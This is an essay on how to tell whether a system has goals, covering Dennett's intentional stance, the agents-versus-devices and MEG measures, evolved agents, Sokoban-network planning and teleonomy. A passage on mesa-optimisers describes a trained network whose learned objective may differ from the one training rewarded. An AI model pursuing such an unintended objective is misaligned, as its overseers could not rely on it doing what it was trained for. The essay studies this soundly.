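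Suppose this computer plays chess against itself. You could predict the next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over many thousands of ticks, or by looking for the best move on the board. Dennett describes the change from cells to chess as two steps, first to the computer's symbols and states, then to the game. Only the second step uses the intentional stance, so only that step bears on whether goals add anything to a reading of the program.

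The second step can still shorten the description a lot. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go. The network can play well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is a few words long.

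### What B and C share

In the corridor, a goal description shortens the explanation much less. "It is trying to end up on the lamp's side" takes about as many words as the two-row table of lamp positions and turns, and the table includes no goal. The corridor therefore shows that one description can fit two mechanisms, but not that the description has to be about goals.

Koza, Rice and Roughgarden's simulated lizard is a better example. If its goal is to spend as little time as possible per catch, we can use algebra to work out how far it should chase insects. That prediction applies to any program that does the task well, whatever calculation the program uses.

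Dennett also suggests that evolved systems should fit such descriptions because selection tends to keep whatever follows principles of good design. The system doesn't need to contain a statement of those principles. A bird's wing conforms to the laws of aerodynamics, although the laws are not written anywhere in the bird. A forager can likewise follow the best rule for its task without containing that rule or any representation of a goal.

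A goal description predicts an agent's behaviour only to the extent that selection has fitted that behaviour to the goal. Some of Atkin and Cohen's best robots took sonar readings they didn't need, and Beer's agent caught any diamond that fell exactly above its centre. An observer relying on the goal description would have to treat these cases as noise, even though they could be predicted from the mechanism.

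A short description can also take a lot of computation to use. Listing the 243 rules of Robby, the can-collecting robot, takes about 680 bits. "It is trying to collect as many cans as possible" is far shorter, but nobody who relied on it would expect Robby to leave a can behind as a marker. To predict that from the goal, you would have to add the limits on Robby's memory and sight, then find the best strategy under them through a search much like the one that evolved Robby.

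The mechanist's argument in the last section assumed that a goal explains something only if it makes a difference to what happens. Dennett replies that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is already finding a cause. He imagines a restaurant with an English sign in its window offering a free lunch. The sign will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour will matter less than changing its meaning. In the corridor, moving the lamp to the other side reverses the turn in both programs, but storing the lamp's side in a different memory cell changes nothing. That supports explaining the turn by the lamp's side without mentioning the memory cell. However, a mechanist can agree, because the lamp's side is an ordinary cause and not a goal.

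### Two patterns in the same behaviour

Supporters of the pattern view can define a mistake as a departure from the pattern. This seems to solve the problem raised at the end of the last section, that a plain list of inputs and outputs gives no basis for calling anything an error. But what counts as a mistake then depends on which pattern the observer picks.

Dennett accepts this. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what a third person will do. Each uses a different account of her beliefs and desires, and each allows for some losses. Both could make money over many years while disagreeing about important cases and about which of her actions were noise. Dennett thinks there might be no further fact about which account was correct. He still rejects some methods of prediction, such as astrology, because nobody has got rich by betting on them.

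The choice matters for Bejjani and colleagues' agents, which had no fitness function. Late in a run, "they go ashore for biomass and come back" fits many of them, and one that dies inland looks like a failure. Early in the same run, the best short description might be "they drift ashore and die". An agent that got back would be an exception to that description, but nobody would call its return a mistake.

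Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is well established in the system, a short program should be enough to do the interpreting. Programs B and C should both do well on this test. For B, the interpretation is "1 in the cell means the lamp was on the left", and for C it is "being at the left-hand wall means the lamp was on the left". Interpreting a stone as a chess player would probably require writing each move into the interpretation.

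### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal and assumes that it mostly acts to achieve that goal. The observer sees only behaviour and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

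P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is their probability averaged over all the devices.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to what is in the next cell and to the last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The calculation treats every pattern of responses as equally likely beforehand, so the first move in a new situation has a probability of 1/4. After the triangle has made the same move three times in a situation, the probability of that move there rises to 4/7. Repetitive behaviour therefore makes D high.

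The goals are the four balloons. For each balloon, the computer works out the best moves from every cell. It then assumes that the triangle makes a best move with some fixed probability, and averages over all values of that probability and over the balloons. G is high when the triangle takes a direct route to a balloon.

The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

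| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for magenta, then for green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

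The magenta balloon's difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1. The blue balloon shows that an agent can perform badly and still count as one, because a simple device is unlikely to reach that balloon at all.

Two of the verdicts depend heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. The path towards magenta and then green scores 30.3 as an agent only if goals can change on the way. Otherwise it scores 92.1, and the verdict switches to device. The random path is classed as a device, with 92% probability, only because the calculation has no third option. Guessing 1/4 for every move would score 138.6, which is better than either description.

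### The corridor as a device and as an agent

A simplified version of this calculation works for the corridor. Orseau and colleagues' grid devices can't remember a lamp, so this version allows the device description to use the lamp's side, and it counts only the turn at the fork. There are ten trials, five with the lamp on each side, and programs B and C turn correctly in all ten.

The device description has an unknown probability of turning left for each lamp position. If all values are equally likely beforehand, the probability of five identical turns at one position is 1/6, so D = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The agent description has one goal, to reach the lamp's side, and one unknown error rate. The probability of ten correct turns is then G = 1/11, so B and C each have a 36/47 probability of being an agent, or about 77%. For program A, which always turns left, D is still 1/36 but G is 1/2,772,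 so the probability is about 1%.

This seemingly correct answer depends on which goals and device descriptions the observer considers. If the observer also allows the goal "reach the left-hand arm" and gives both goals equal weight, A, B and C each have a 62% probability of being agents. If instead the device description is the single rule "turn to the side the lamp was on", with one error rate, it predicts the behaviour of B and C as well as the goal does, and their probability of being agents falls to 50%.

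Orseau and colleagues expect ties like this in simple cases. Like Dennett, they treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. In the corridor, too, the goal description has no real advantage over a well-chosen rule.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss how to set the starting probabilities for a much wider range of devices. One standard method gives a description of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But a device can then contain a general-purpose planner plus a goal. The planner has a fixed length, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits. They suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, and everything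 may start to look like an agent. They suggest correcting for that with an extra penalty on long goals. They acknowledge that the result is relative to the observer, and these adjustments show how much the observer has to decide.

### How much better than chance a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the same idea but compare a goal description with chance rather than with a device. They ask how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome.

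The assumption must allow for agents that are only partly successful. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. For a single choice, this means that the predicted probability of option *d* in situation *s* is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the utility expected from *d* in that situation. If β is zero, the prediction is pure chance. As β grows, the prediction concentrates on the best option. With *n* options, the measure is

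MEG = max over β of the average of [log(predicted probability of the actual choice) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". For a series of choices, the bracket becomes a sum over all of them.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β also predicts 80%. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

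The fork in the corridor has the same form. Let U be 1 if the agent turns to the lamp's side and 0 if it doesn't. If a program turns to the lamp's side in a share *p* of the trials, the best β predicts exactly that share, and

MEG = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For programs B and C, *p* = 1, so the last two terms are zero and the score is log 2, which is 0.69 in natural logarithms or one bit. For program A, *p* = ½, so the last two terms add up to −log 2 and the score is zero. The table adds two variants of program B and, in the last column, a different utility function.

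| Program | Share of turns to the lamp's side | MEG for "be on the lamp's side" | MEG for "be in the left-hand arm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always turns left | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| B, uses a memory cell | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| C, follows a wall | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| B with a cell that may lose its contents | 0.83 | 0.34 bits | 0 |
| B with its turns reversed | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

B and C get the same score because the formula uses only the choices and their outcomes. Supporters of the pattern view would consider this correct, since the score reflects what the programs share. For the same reason, MEG can't help anyone find out how either program works.

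The reversed program scores a full bit because its turns are just as predictable from the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues note this property and say it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They also suggest an alternative that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than random, which would give the reversed program minus one bit.

In the corridor, *p* is also the fitness score, so MEG for the lamp's side gives the experimenter no new information. MEG is more informative in larger tasks, because it also depends on how difficult the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal square and avoid a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured MEG for the best policy in each version. MEG for the official goal fell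 as the goal became easier, because more policies would do well at it. When they searched for the utility function that gave the highest MEG, MEG stayed high. The agents went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described them better than the official one.

They also prove that if a choice affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the choice scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Program C's first sideways step affects which arm it ends up in only through the wall it then follows. MEG therefore can't show that C goes to the wall in order to make the turn, as an observer would naturally say, rather than just to be at the wall.

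### Does everything maximise something?

A long-standing objection to measures like these is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives one point for doing exactly what the system did and nothing for anything else. The system then has a perfect score, and so does a stone if its function rewards moving exactly as the stone moved.

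Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against the common argument that a capable AI system will avoid choices that work against each other, so its behaviour will maximise some utility function and it will therefore pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's objection to two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent choices and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that consistency alone is compatible with any behaviour.

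Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She takes "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is narrower than maximising some utility function, because it excludes goals such as "make exactly these movements".

One reply to the objection is to prefer simple utility functions. A function that rewards Robby for following its 243 rules has to contain those rules, so it is no shorter than the list it was supposed to replace. By Dennett's test, it captures no pattern that wasn't already in the list. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah makes a similar suggestion about two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move, and the other looks up the same moves in a table. Shah thinks that following the table may be too odd and complicated to count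 as a goal. He says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory, and would rather judge a goal by whether it predicts what the program does when the rules of the game change, which a later section discusses.

The other reply is to fix the utility function, or at least what it can depend on, before looking at the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function can depend directly on its actions. They avoid this by measuring MEG with respect to outcomes that exclude the actions. Orseau and colleagues similarly allowed only four balloons as goals.

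Both replies deal with the stone and with Robby's list of rules, but not with program A, because "be in the left-hand arm" is a short description of an outcome that A achieves every time. The observer can exclude this goal by deciding in advance to ask only about the lamp. A's score of zero then shows only that it isn't directed at the lamp's side, and it may still be directed at something else.

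The choice of what counts as an outcome can also hide a goal. If the utility function can depend on the arm but not on where the lamp was, B and C score zero under every such function, because they go left in half the trials and right in the other half. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that receive instructions, whose goals can be detected only if the measurement includes the instructions. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the system has none.

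### Recent measurements on language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar ideas to language models, where a low score is even harder to interpret. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't working towards the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a given goal. Some psychological tests similarly measure how long people keep working on ever larger tasks for the same reward, or on anagrams that may have no solution.

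Two versions of program B show what this adds. In the first, the memory cell loses its contents in 34% of trials, and the program guesses in those trials. In the second, the cell never fails, but the program ignores it in 34% of trials and guesses. Both turn correctly 83% of the time, so both score 0.34 bits on MEG. But a researcher who tested the memory separately could tell that only the first makes full use of the memory it has, and would call only that version fully directed at the lamp's side.

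This approach also avoids the objection that everything maximises something, because the researcher chooses the goal and gives it to the model beforehand. But the result shows only how thoroughly the model pursues that goal, not whether it has others. An evolved agent has usually received no instructions, so a researcher would have to propose a goal for it. The obvious choice is the fitness function, but using it would only show how well the agent pursues what the experimenter rewarded.

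*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* goes further by describing standard ability tests followed by controlled changes to the agent's surroundings and tasks with more than one goal. These changes and tasks let an observer see more situations in which rival goals can lead to different actions. The paper also combines the tests with probes of the model's internal representations. MacDermott and colleagues had already suggested that knowing a network's internal workings might reveal which outcomes it is directed at, although they thought behavioural measures were more practical for now.

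## The view that goals are internal states to be looked for

Probing a network for its goals only makes sense if a goal is something that can be found inside it. On this view, an agent has a goal when some internal state represents an outcome and guides the agent's actions towards it. Mechanistic and goal-based explanations are then compatible, because the goal is part of the mechanism. The goal also affects what the agent does, as the mechanist demanded. And no later event has to explain an earlier one, because the state exists before the agent acts.

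On this view, only inspecting an agent's internal workings can settle whether it has a goal, since those workings can differ between agents that behave alike. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compares two types of small network that evolved in the same environment, one in which signals only pass forwards and one in which the elements also constrain one another. She looks for the requirements of having goals in the networks' informational and causal properties.

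### What an internal goal has to do

Someone looking for an internal goal can start with three criteria:

1. The state carries information about something absent, which the agent can't sense at that moment.
2. The agent uses this information when it acts.
3. Changing the state redirects the agent's behaviour to match.

The absence requirement excludes simple reflexes, and the use requirement excludes memory that no instruction reads. Changing the state helps distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

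Program B meets all three conditions. Its memory cell still shows which side the lamp was on after the lamp has gone dark, the program reads the cell at the fork, and replacing the 1 with a 2 sends the agent the other way. But the cell doesn't hold a goal, because the 1 can be read as a record ("the lamp was on the left") or as an instruction ("turn left"), and neither is an outcome.

The state therefore also has to stand for an outcome. The philosopher John Searle distinguished beliefs from intentions by their "direction of fit", an idea that Tekülve and Schöner apply to models of the nervous system in *Neural dynamic concepts for intentional systems*. A belief has to match the world, whereas the world has to come to match an intention. A till receipt and a shopping list differ in the same way, even if they list the same items. If the receipt doesn't match the shopping, the receipt is wrong,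 but if the list doesn't match, the shopper has more to buy.

A fourth hypothetical program for the corridor does store an outcome. It requires the agent to sense its own position. The agent starts at (0, 0), the fork is at (0, 4), and the two arms end at (−2, 4) and (2, 4).

```
Program D
  lamp on the left:    WRITE (-2, 4) to the memory cell
  lamp on the right:   WRITE (2, 4) to the memory cell
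  at every later step: READ the cell
                       if it equals the agent's position, stop
                       otherwise take an open step that brings them closer
```

Program D makes the same turns as program B, but the two respond differently when an investigator edits their memory. Writing (0, 2) into program D's cell makes the agent stop halfway along the corridor, and writing any other reachable position should send it there, as long as it never has to step further from that position on the way. Only two values have any effect in program B's cell, so writing a 7 there would leave the agent with no instruction to turn.

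Andre's maps fall somewhere between B and D. A mark records where there is gold that the agent can't currently sense, and the map-user relies on the marks to find it. Moving a mark to an empty cell should send the map-user to the wrong place, so the maps plausibly meet all three criteria. But a mark with no gold under it is a mistake in the map, which makes the mark a record rather than a goal. The map-user's code is what sends it towards marked cells and not away from them. It is also reasonable to say that a mark becomes a destination once the map-user reads it, because the mark specifies a place and leaves the map-user to produce the moves that lead there.

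### Measuring what a network represents

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, turn the requirement of absence into a number. They measure what an agent's internal states reveal about its surroundings beyond what its sensors reveal. Their measure, R, can be written as

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

where E is the state of the surroundings, S the state of the sensors and M the internal state. H is uncertainty in bits, so R is the amount by which the internal state reduces the uncertainty that the sensors leave. A digital camera scores zero, because its sensor determines everything it stores.

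The measure also applies to earlier states of the surroundings, such as which side the lamp was on. When program B reaches the fork, its sensors read the same whichever side that was, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The memory cell removes that uncertainty, so R is one bit. Program C's sensors detect which wall is beside it, and this already reveals the lamp's side, so its R is zero. This fits the idea that C keeps the information in its position rather than in an internal state.

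Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents that moved along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid while blocks fell diagonally towards them. An agent had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. It had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor readings were consistent with both sizes of block or neither. The task required memory, because an agent had to compare readings from at least two steps to know which way a block was moving.

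They evolved ordinary neural networks and "Markov brains", which are networks of on/off nodes connected by logic gates, with 200 runs of each. After 10,000 generations, 18 of the Markov-brain runs had produced an agent that made all 80 decisions correctly, while the best neural network made 77 correctly. Average R rose in both groups, and more in the Markov brains. Among the final Markov brains, those that represented more of their surroundings, as measured by R, tended to be fitter (a correlation of 0.55), but this wasn't true of the neural networks (−0.10).

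R also doesn't show whether an agent uses the information. A version of program B that wrote to its cell but never read it would still score one bit. Marstaller and colleagues have indirect evidence of use. As the Markov brains evolved, their sensor readings became less informative about their next movements, which suggests that their internal nodes had more influence.

R doesn't measure goals, either. Marstaller and colleagues exclude information about "imagined worlds" from R, and an outcome that has yet to happen is imagined in this sense. Letting E be a later state, such as the arm the agent ends up in, wouldn't solve the problem. Program B's cell determines the turn, so it carries one bit about the final arm as well as one bit about the lamp. Program D's cell carries the same amounts. Anything that affects where an agent ends up carries information about that place, so the difference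 between a goal and a remembered cue must lie in how the agent uses the state.

### A test borrowed from infant psychology

In *The elementary nature of purposive behavior*, Watson (2005) tested evolved agents for intentions directly. Each agent lived on a 10-by-10 grid with 30 containers, each holding something beneficial or harmful. The agent could sense a container's contents only briefly and from a distance, so it had to rely on memory once it was next to the container. A small neural network controlled the agent, and evolution could change both the connections and the number of nodes. The best 20% of each generation became the parents of the next.

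Watson counts behaviour as purposive if it reaches the same end from different situations, persists until it gets there, and takes an efficient route. All the selected agents met this standard by 300 generations. He sets a higher standard for intentions. The agent must be able to act differently in the same surroundings because its internal state is different. For what he calls strong intentionality, that difference must involve how the agent represents its goal.

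His model for this was the psychologist Jean Piaget's test of object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Piaget thought infants acquired this understanding in six stages during their first two years. At the fourth stage, at around eight months, infants who have watched someone cover an attractive object start to remove the cover. The experimenter also checks that they leave the cover alone when it isn't hiding anything, to rule out a simple interest in the cover itself. The infant's reaching towards the cover is about the hidden object.

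By 4,000 generations, 90% of Watson's agents passed a test based on this one. In another test, the behaviour of 67% of them was consistent with being about the container's contents. More than half of the successful agents had just one hidden node and one memory node. Watson concludes that purposive and intentional behaviour needs very little neural structure.

The small size of the networks also suggests how little the test requires. Here is a hypothetical rule that needs only one memory node:

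```
benefit sensed at a distance:   set the node to 1
harm sensed at a distance:      set the node to 0
next to a container:            enter if the node is 1, otherwise turn away
```

An agent with this rule would approach a container after sensing something good in it and avoid the same container after sensing something bad, which is the pattern the infant test is meant to detect. But the rule is program B with a container in place of the fork. The node records what is in the container, and the tendency to enter containers with good contents is part of the rule.

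Whether this counts as having an intention depends on what "representing a goal" means. Watson requires only that the agent represent the object it is after. Someone who wants a state with the direction of fit of an intention will also require a representation of getting the object, which the rule above lacks. So the 90% result is good evidence that memory of something out of sight guided the agents, but weak evidence that they contained goals.

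### Giving agents "motivations"

Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, published a more direct comparison in 2001. Their agents lived on a line of 900 cells, where they could eat grass, move, rest, jump and mate. One population received two extra inputs, called motivations. In units of the energy an agent uses by resting for one step, these were

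motivation to find food = (10,000 − energy) / 10,000, or 0 if that is negative

motivation to mate = energy / 5,000, or 1 if that is larger

An agent with 2,000 units of energy therefore has a food motivation of 0.8 and a mating motivation of 0.4. With 8,000 units, the figures are 0.2 and 1.

All agents began with the same hand-written responses, which included eating any grass they found and trying to mate with any neighbour. Motivations had no effect at first, because their connections started at zero. Evolution then produced agents that seldom mated when their energy was low and mated readily when it was high. This saved a lot of energy, because the parents had to give a child 1,000 units and a portion of grass supplied 200.

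When grass was scarce, both populations died out. When the supply was intermediate, only the population with motivations survived. When grass was plentiful, both survived, but the population with motivations was larger. Burtsev and colleagues take this to show how purposeful behaviour can evolve.

However, agents in the other population had no information about their own energy, so the result shows that sensing one's energy is useful. An input labelled "fuel gauge" would have had the same effect. The motivations represent the agent's present condition, as a belief does. The nearest thing to a stored outcome is the 10,000 in the food formula, an "optimal" energy level that the formula compares with the agent's own. Burtsev and colleagues wrote that number into the formula, outside the network that evolved.

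The same reasoning applies to Seth's foragers, whose battery levels affected how they responded to food and water. A low battery redirects the agent, so battery level meets the criterion about changing the state. But the level represents the agent's current charge, and nothing in the agent represents a full battery.

### Systems that search for actions

AI safety researchers have a stricter definition of an internal goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through actions, plans or other options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible networks for ones that perform well. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call it a "mesa-optimiser".

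On this view, a system can be optimised for something without itself optimising for it. Training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier doesn't usually search for anything when it labels a picture. In the corridor, selection would favour programs A to D according to how often they turn correctly, but none of the four compares alternative actions. Even program D only takes the next step that reduces a difference.

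The distinction matters for safety because a learned objective may not be the one that training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two match "inner alignment". When they wrote, no trained agent was known to clearly meet the definition. The best candidate since then is an agent that plays a puzzle game.

### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network researchers have studied most closely learned the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions bring. It wasn't evolved, and nobody gave it a model of how moves change the board or a procedure for planning. Its internal state has a separate set of numbers for each square, which makes it unusually easy to inspect.

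Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in three steps that resemble the criteria above. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to predict the direction in which a box would later leave each square. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. The predicted moves tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

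The researchers then changed the network's plans. They made 400 levels that the network could solve by a short or a long route, and in which it normally took the short one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. To redirect the network, the researchers added its internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the network solved by the long route after they made these changes in the last of its three layers.

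| What they redirected | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changes to the earlier layers worked less well for boxes, with success rates of 56% and 73%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels, using a version of the network they had trained. They could change a box's next move as intended 49% of the time on average. At least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5% of the time.

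The agent also seems to put off pushing a box while its plan is still poor. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable times, and making it wait six steps at the start eliminates about three-quarters of the early circles.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network makes its plans. A channel is a grid with one number per square. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned routes. In a "box moves right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. When they erased the memory of these 59 channels between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and agent moves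 changed the agent's next action as intended 88% of the time.

Roughly, the network plans by marking short pieces of route next to boxes and targets. Its connections then extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads to a dead end. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. Much the same mechanism appeared in four other networks, trained separately.

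These routes meet the criteria better than anything in the evolved agents above. They describe pushes that haven't happened yet, the network uses them, and changing them usually changes what the agent does. They also have an intention's direction of fit, since the agent then makes the board match them.

The evidence for a goal behind the routes is weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed and followed a better one. Something other than the current route therefore determines which routes are good. A represented objective, such as having every box on a target, is the obvious candidate, but they couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was. Changing the internal pattern for which target the agent would fill next also had little effect, succeeding in at most 13% of cases. They concluded, with low confidence, that the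 network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, found competing routes and the mechanism that chooses between them. They now say that the network is a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function, meaning that the numbers in the channels also measure how good a move is. But those numbers don't reflect a route's length, although training deducted 0.1 points for every step. The network usually prefers short routes because their two ends meet sooner, completing them before longer ones. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

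So the preference for short routes comes from a race between them and is not written down anywhere as an objective. Whether the network has an internal goal under the 2019 definition therefore depends on how explicit an "internally represented objective" has to be. The finding that it has an internal plan depends much less on the definition, and it is secure because two groups supported it with several kinds of intervention.

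### Too strict and too loose

One objection is that definitions like these exclude nearly everything that has evolved. Koza's ant has no memory, Seth's foragers have no state that represents an outcome, and Robby gets its moves from a lookup table. If having a goal also requires search, program D fails too. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a paper on AI agents, is stricter still and reserves purposiveness for systems that regulate their own goals, rather than having them fixed entirely by commands, rewards or a designer's script. The table compares four systems under increasingly strict requirements.

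| Requirement | Thermostat | Program B | Program D | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an internal state redirects behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That state stands for an outcome | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for planned routes |
| The system searches for ways to reach an outcome | No | No | No | Disputed |
| The system regulates its own goals | No | No | No | No evidence |

People who hold the internal-state view can accept that most evolved strategies fail their test for having a goal. They never claimed that every successful forager would have one, and they can treat its absence as a discovery about how the forager works. This is a good reply, but they still need another explanation for why goal-based descriptions predict the behavior of agents that have no internal goals, and the pattern view offers one.

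The opposite objection is that too many things meet the looser requirements. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 15. The setting stands for a temperature the room doesn't have yet, the thermostat compares the two and heats the room until they match, and turning the dial changes the result. A thermostat therefore has a goal by these standards, while program B doesn't. Requiring search would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude program D. Another option is to accept that a thermostat has a very simple goal, with one quantity to control and one way of controlling it.

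The step-counter in Avida is a harder case. Its loop ends when its count reaches a stored number, 128. If that number were larger, the agent should walk further before turning back. This structure is much like a thermostat's, but few people would say that the agent's goal is to reach 128. They might say that the number would have to represent something outside the program, such as the end of the path. The number matches the distance to the end on the training paths, but it is also just the position of an instruction in the code.

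A thermostat's setting of 20 stands for a room temperature because someone marked the dial in degrees. Watson discusses Searle's related point that the purposes of a thermostat or a guided missile belong to its designers. He answers that an evolved agent's purposes can be its own, because they come from evolution and not from a programmer. But two programs with identical code could have different origins. If origin decides what a stored number stands for, or whose purpose it serves, then we can't tell whether a program has a goal by inspecting it.

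## The view that goals come from the history of selection

Suppose 200 generations of selection in the corridor produce one copy of program B, and a random-number generator happens to produce another with exactly the same instructions. No one could tell the two apart by inspecting them, but on the historical view they still differ. The WRITE in the evolved copy is for the later turn, because selection kept earlier copies for that effect, but the WRITE in the random copy isn't for anything.

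### Teleonomy

Biologists were long uneasy about attributing purposes to organisms. Some would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them, because that seemed to make a future event cause an earlier one. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for systems directed towards an end. It let biologists describe the turtle's behaviour as end-directed without claiming that the end caused it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that the word also let them reject the idea that evolution follows a plan while accepting that its products behave purposefully.

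The biologist Ernst Mayr later called a process teleonomic if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. The program exists before the process starts, so the endpoint doesn't have to cause earlier events. Mayr mainly meant instructions in DNA, but evolved agents literally have programs. His definition may fit too many of them. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but doesn't seem goal-directed. In the corridor, program A's evolved instruction always takes it to the left-hand arm, so Mayr would apparently have to count it as teleonomic, along with program B.

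### From Wright to Millikan

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright asked what a single trait is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), his answer was that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Noses support glasses, but that isn't why people have noses, so supporting glasses isn't a function of the nose.

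The analysis seems to cover too much. A stick in a stream can lodge against a rock and create the eddy that holds it in place. The stick is there because it makes the eddy, and the eddy results from the stick being there, but few people would say that the stick is for making eddies.

Robert Cummins raised a different problem, which *Functional Analysis and Etiology* discusses. A heart can't pump until it exists, so its pumping can't explain why it exists. In the same way, program B's turn at the fork comes after the WRITE, so the turn can't explain why the WRITE is there.

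*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) avoids both problems by defining an item's function by what its ancestors did. Roughly, an item has a function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. The stick has no function on this account because it isn't a copy of anything. Earlier hearts helped to bring about the present one by pumping, so pumping is its function. Millikan denies that her analysis overlaps with Wright's at all, because he didn't take "because it does Z" to mean that things like X had done Z in the past.

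For the WRITE in program B to have the later turn as its selected function, three things must be true:

1. It is a copy of a WRITE in an ancestor.
2. In ancestors, the WRITE led to correct turns.
3. The present copy exists partly because of those turns.

Critics complain that nobody can test claims like these about animals, whose past mostly can't be recovered. In genetic programming, the computer can store the whole ancestry, and an experimenter can replay it with a change. A lone copy of program B among 99 programs like A wins about seven of every 100 tournaments. If the experimenter disables its WRITE, it scores 0.5 like the rest and wins one on average, so the correct turns account for about six of the wins.

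The record also shows when the function began. The first WRITE that was for the turn was in the offspring of the first program to combine a WRITE with a matching READ. The WRITE in the parent program was not yet for the turn, because no earlier copy had helped with a turn. The same is true of any WRITE that persisted by chance before any program had a matching READ.

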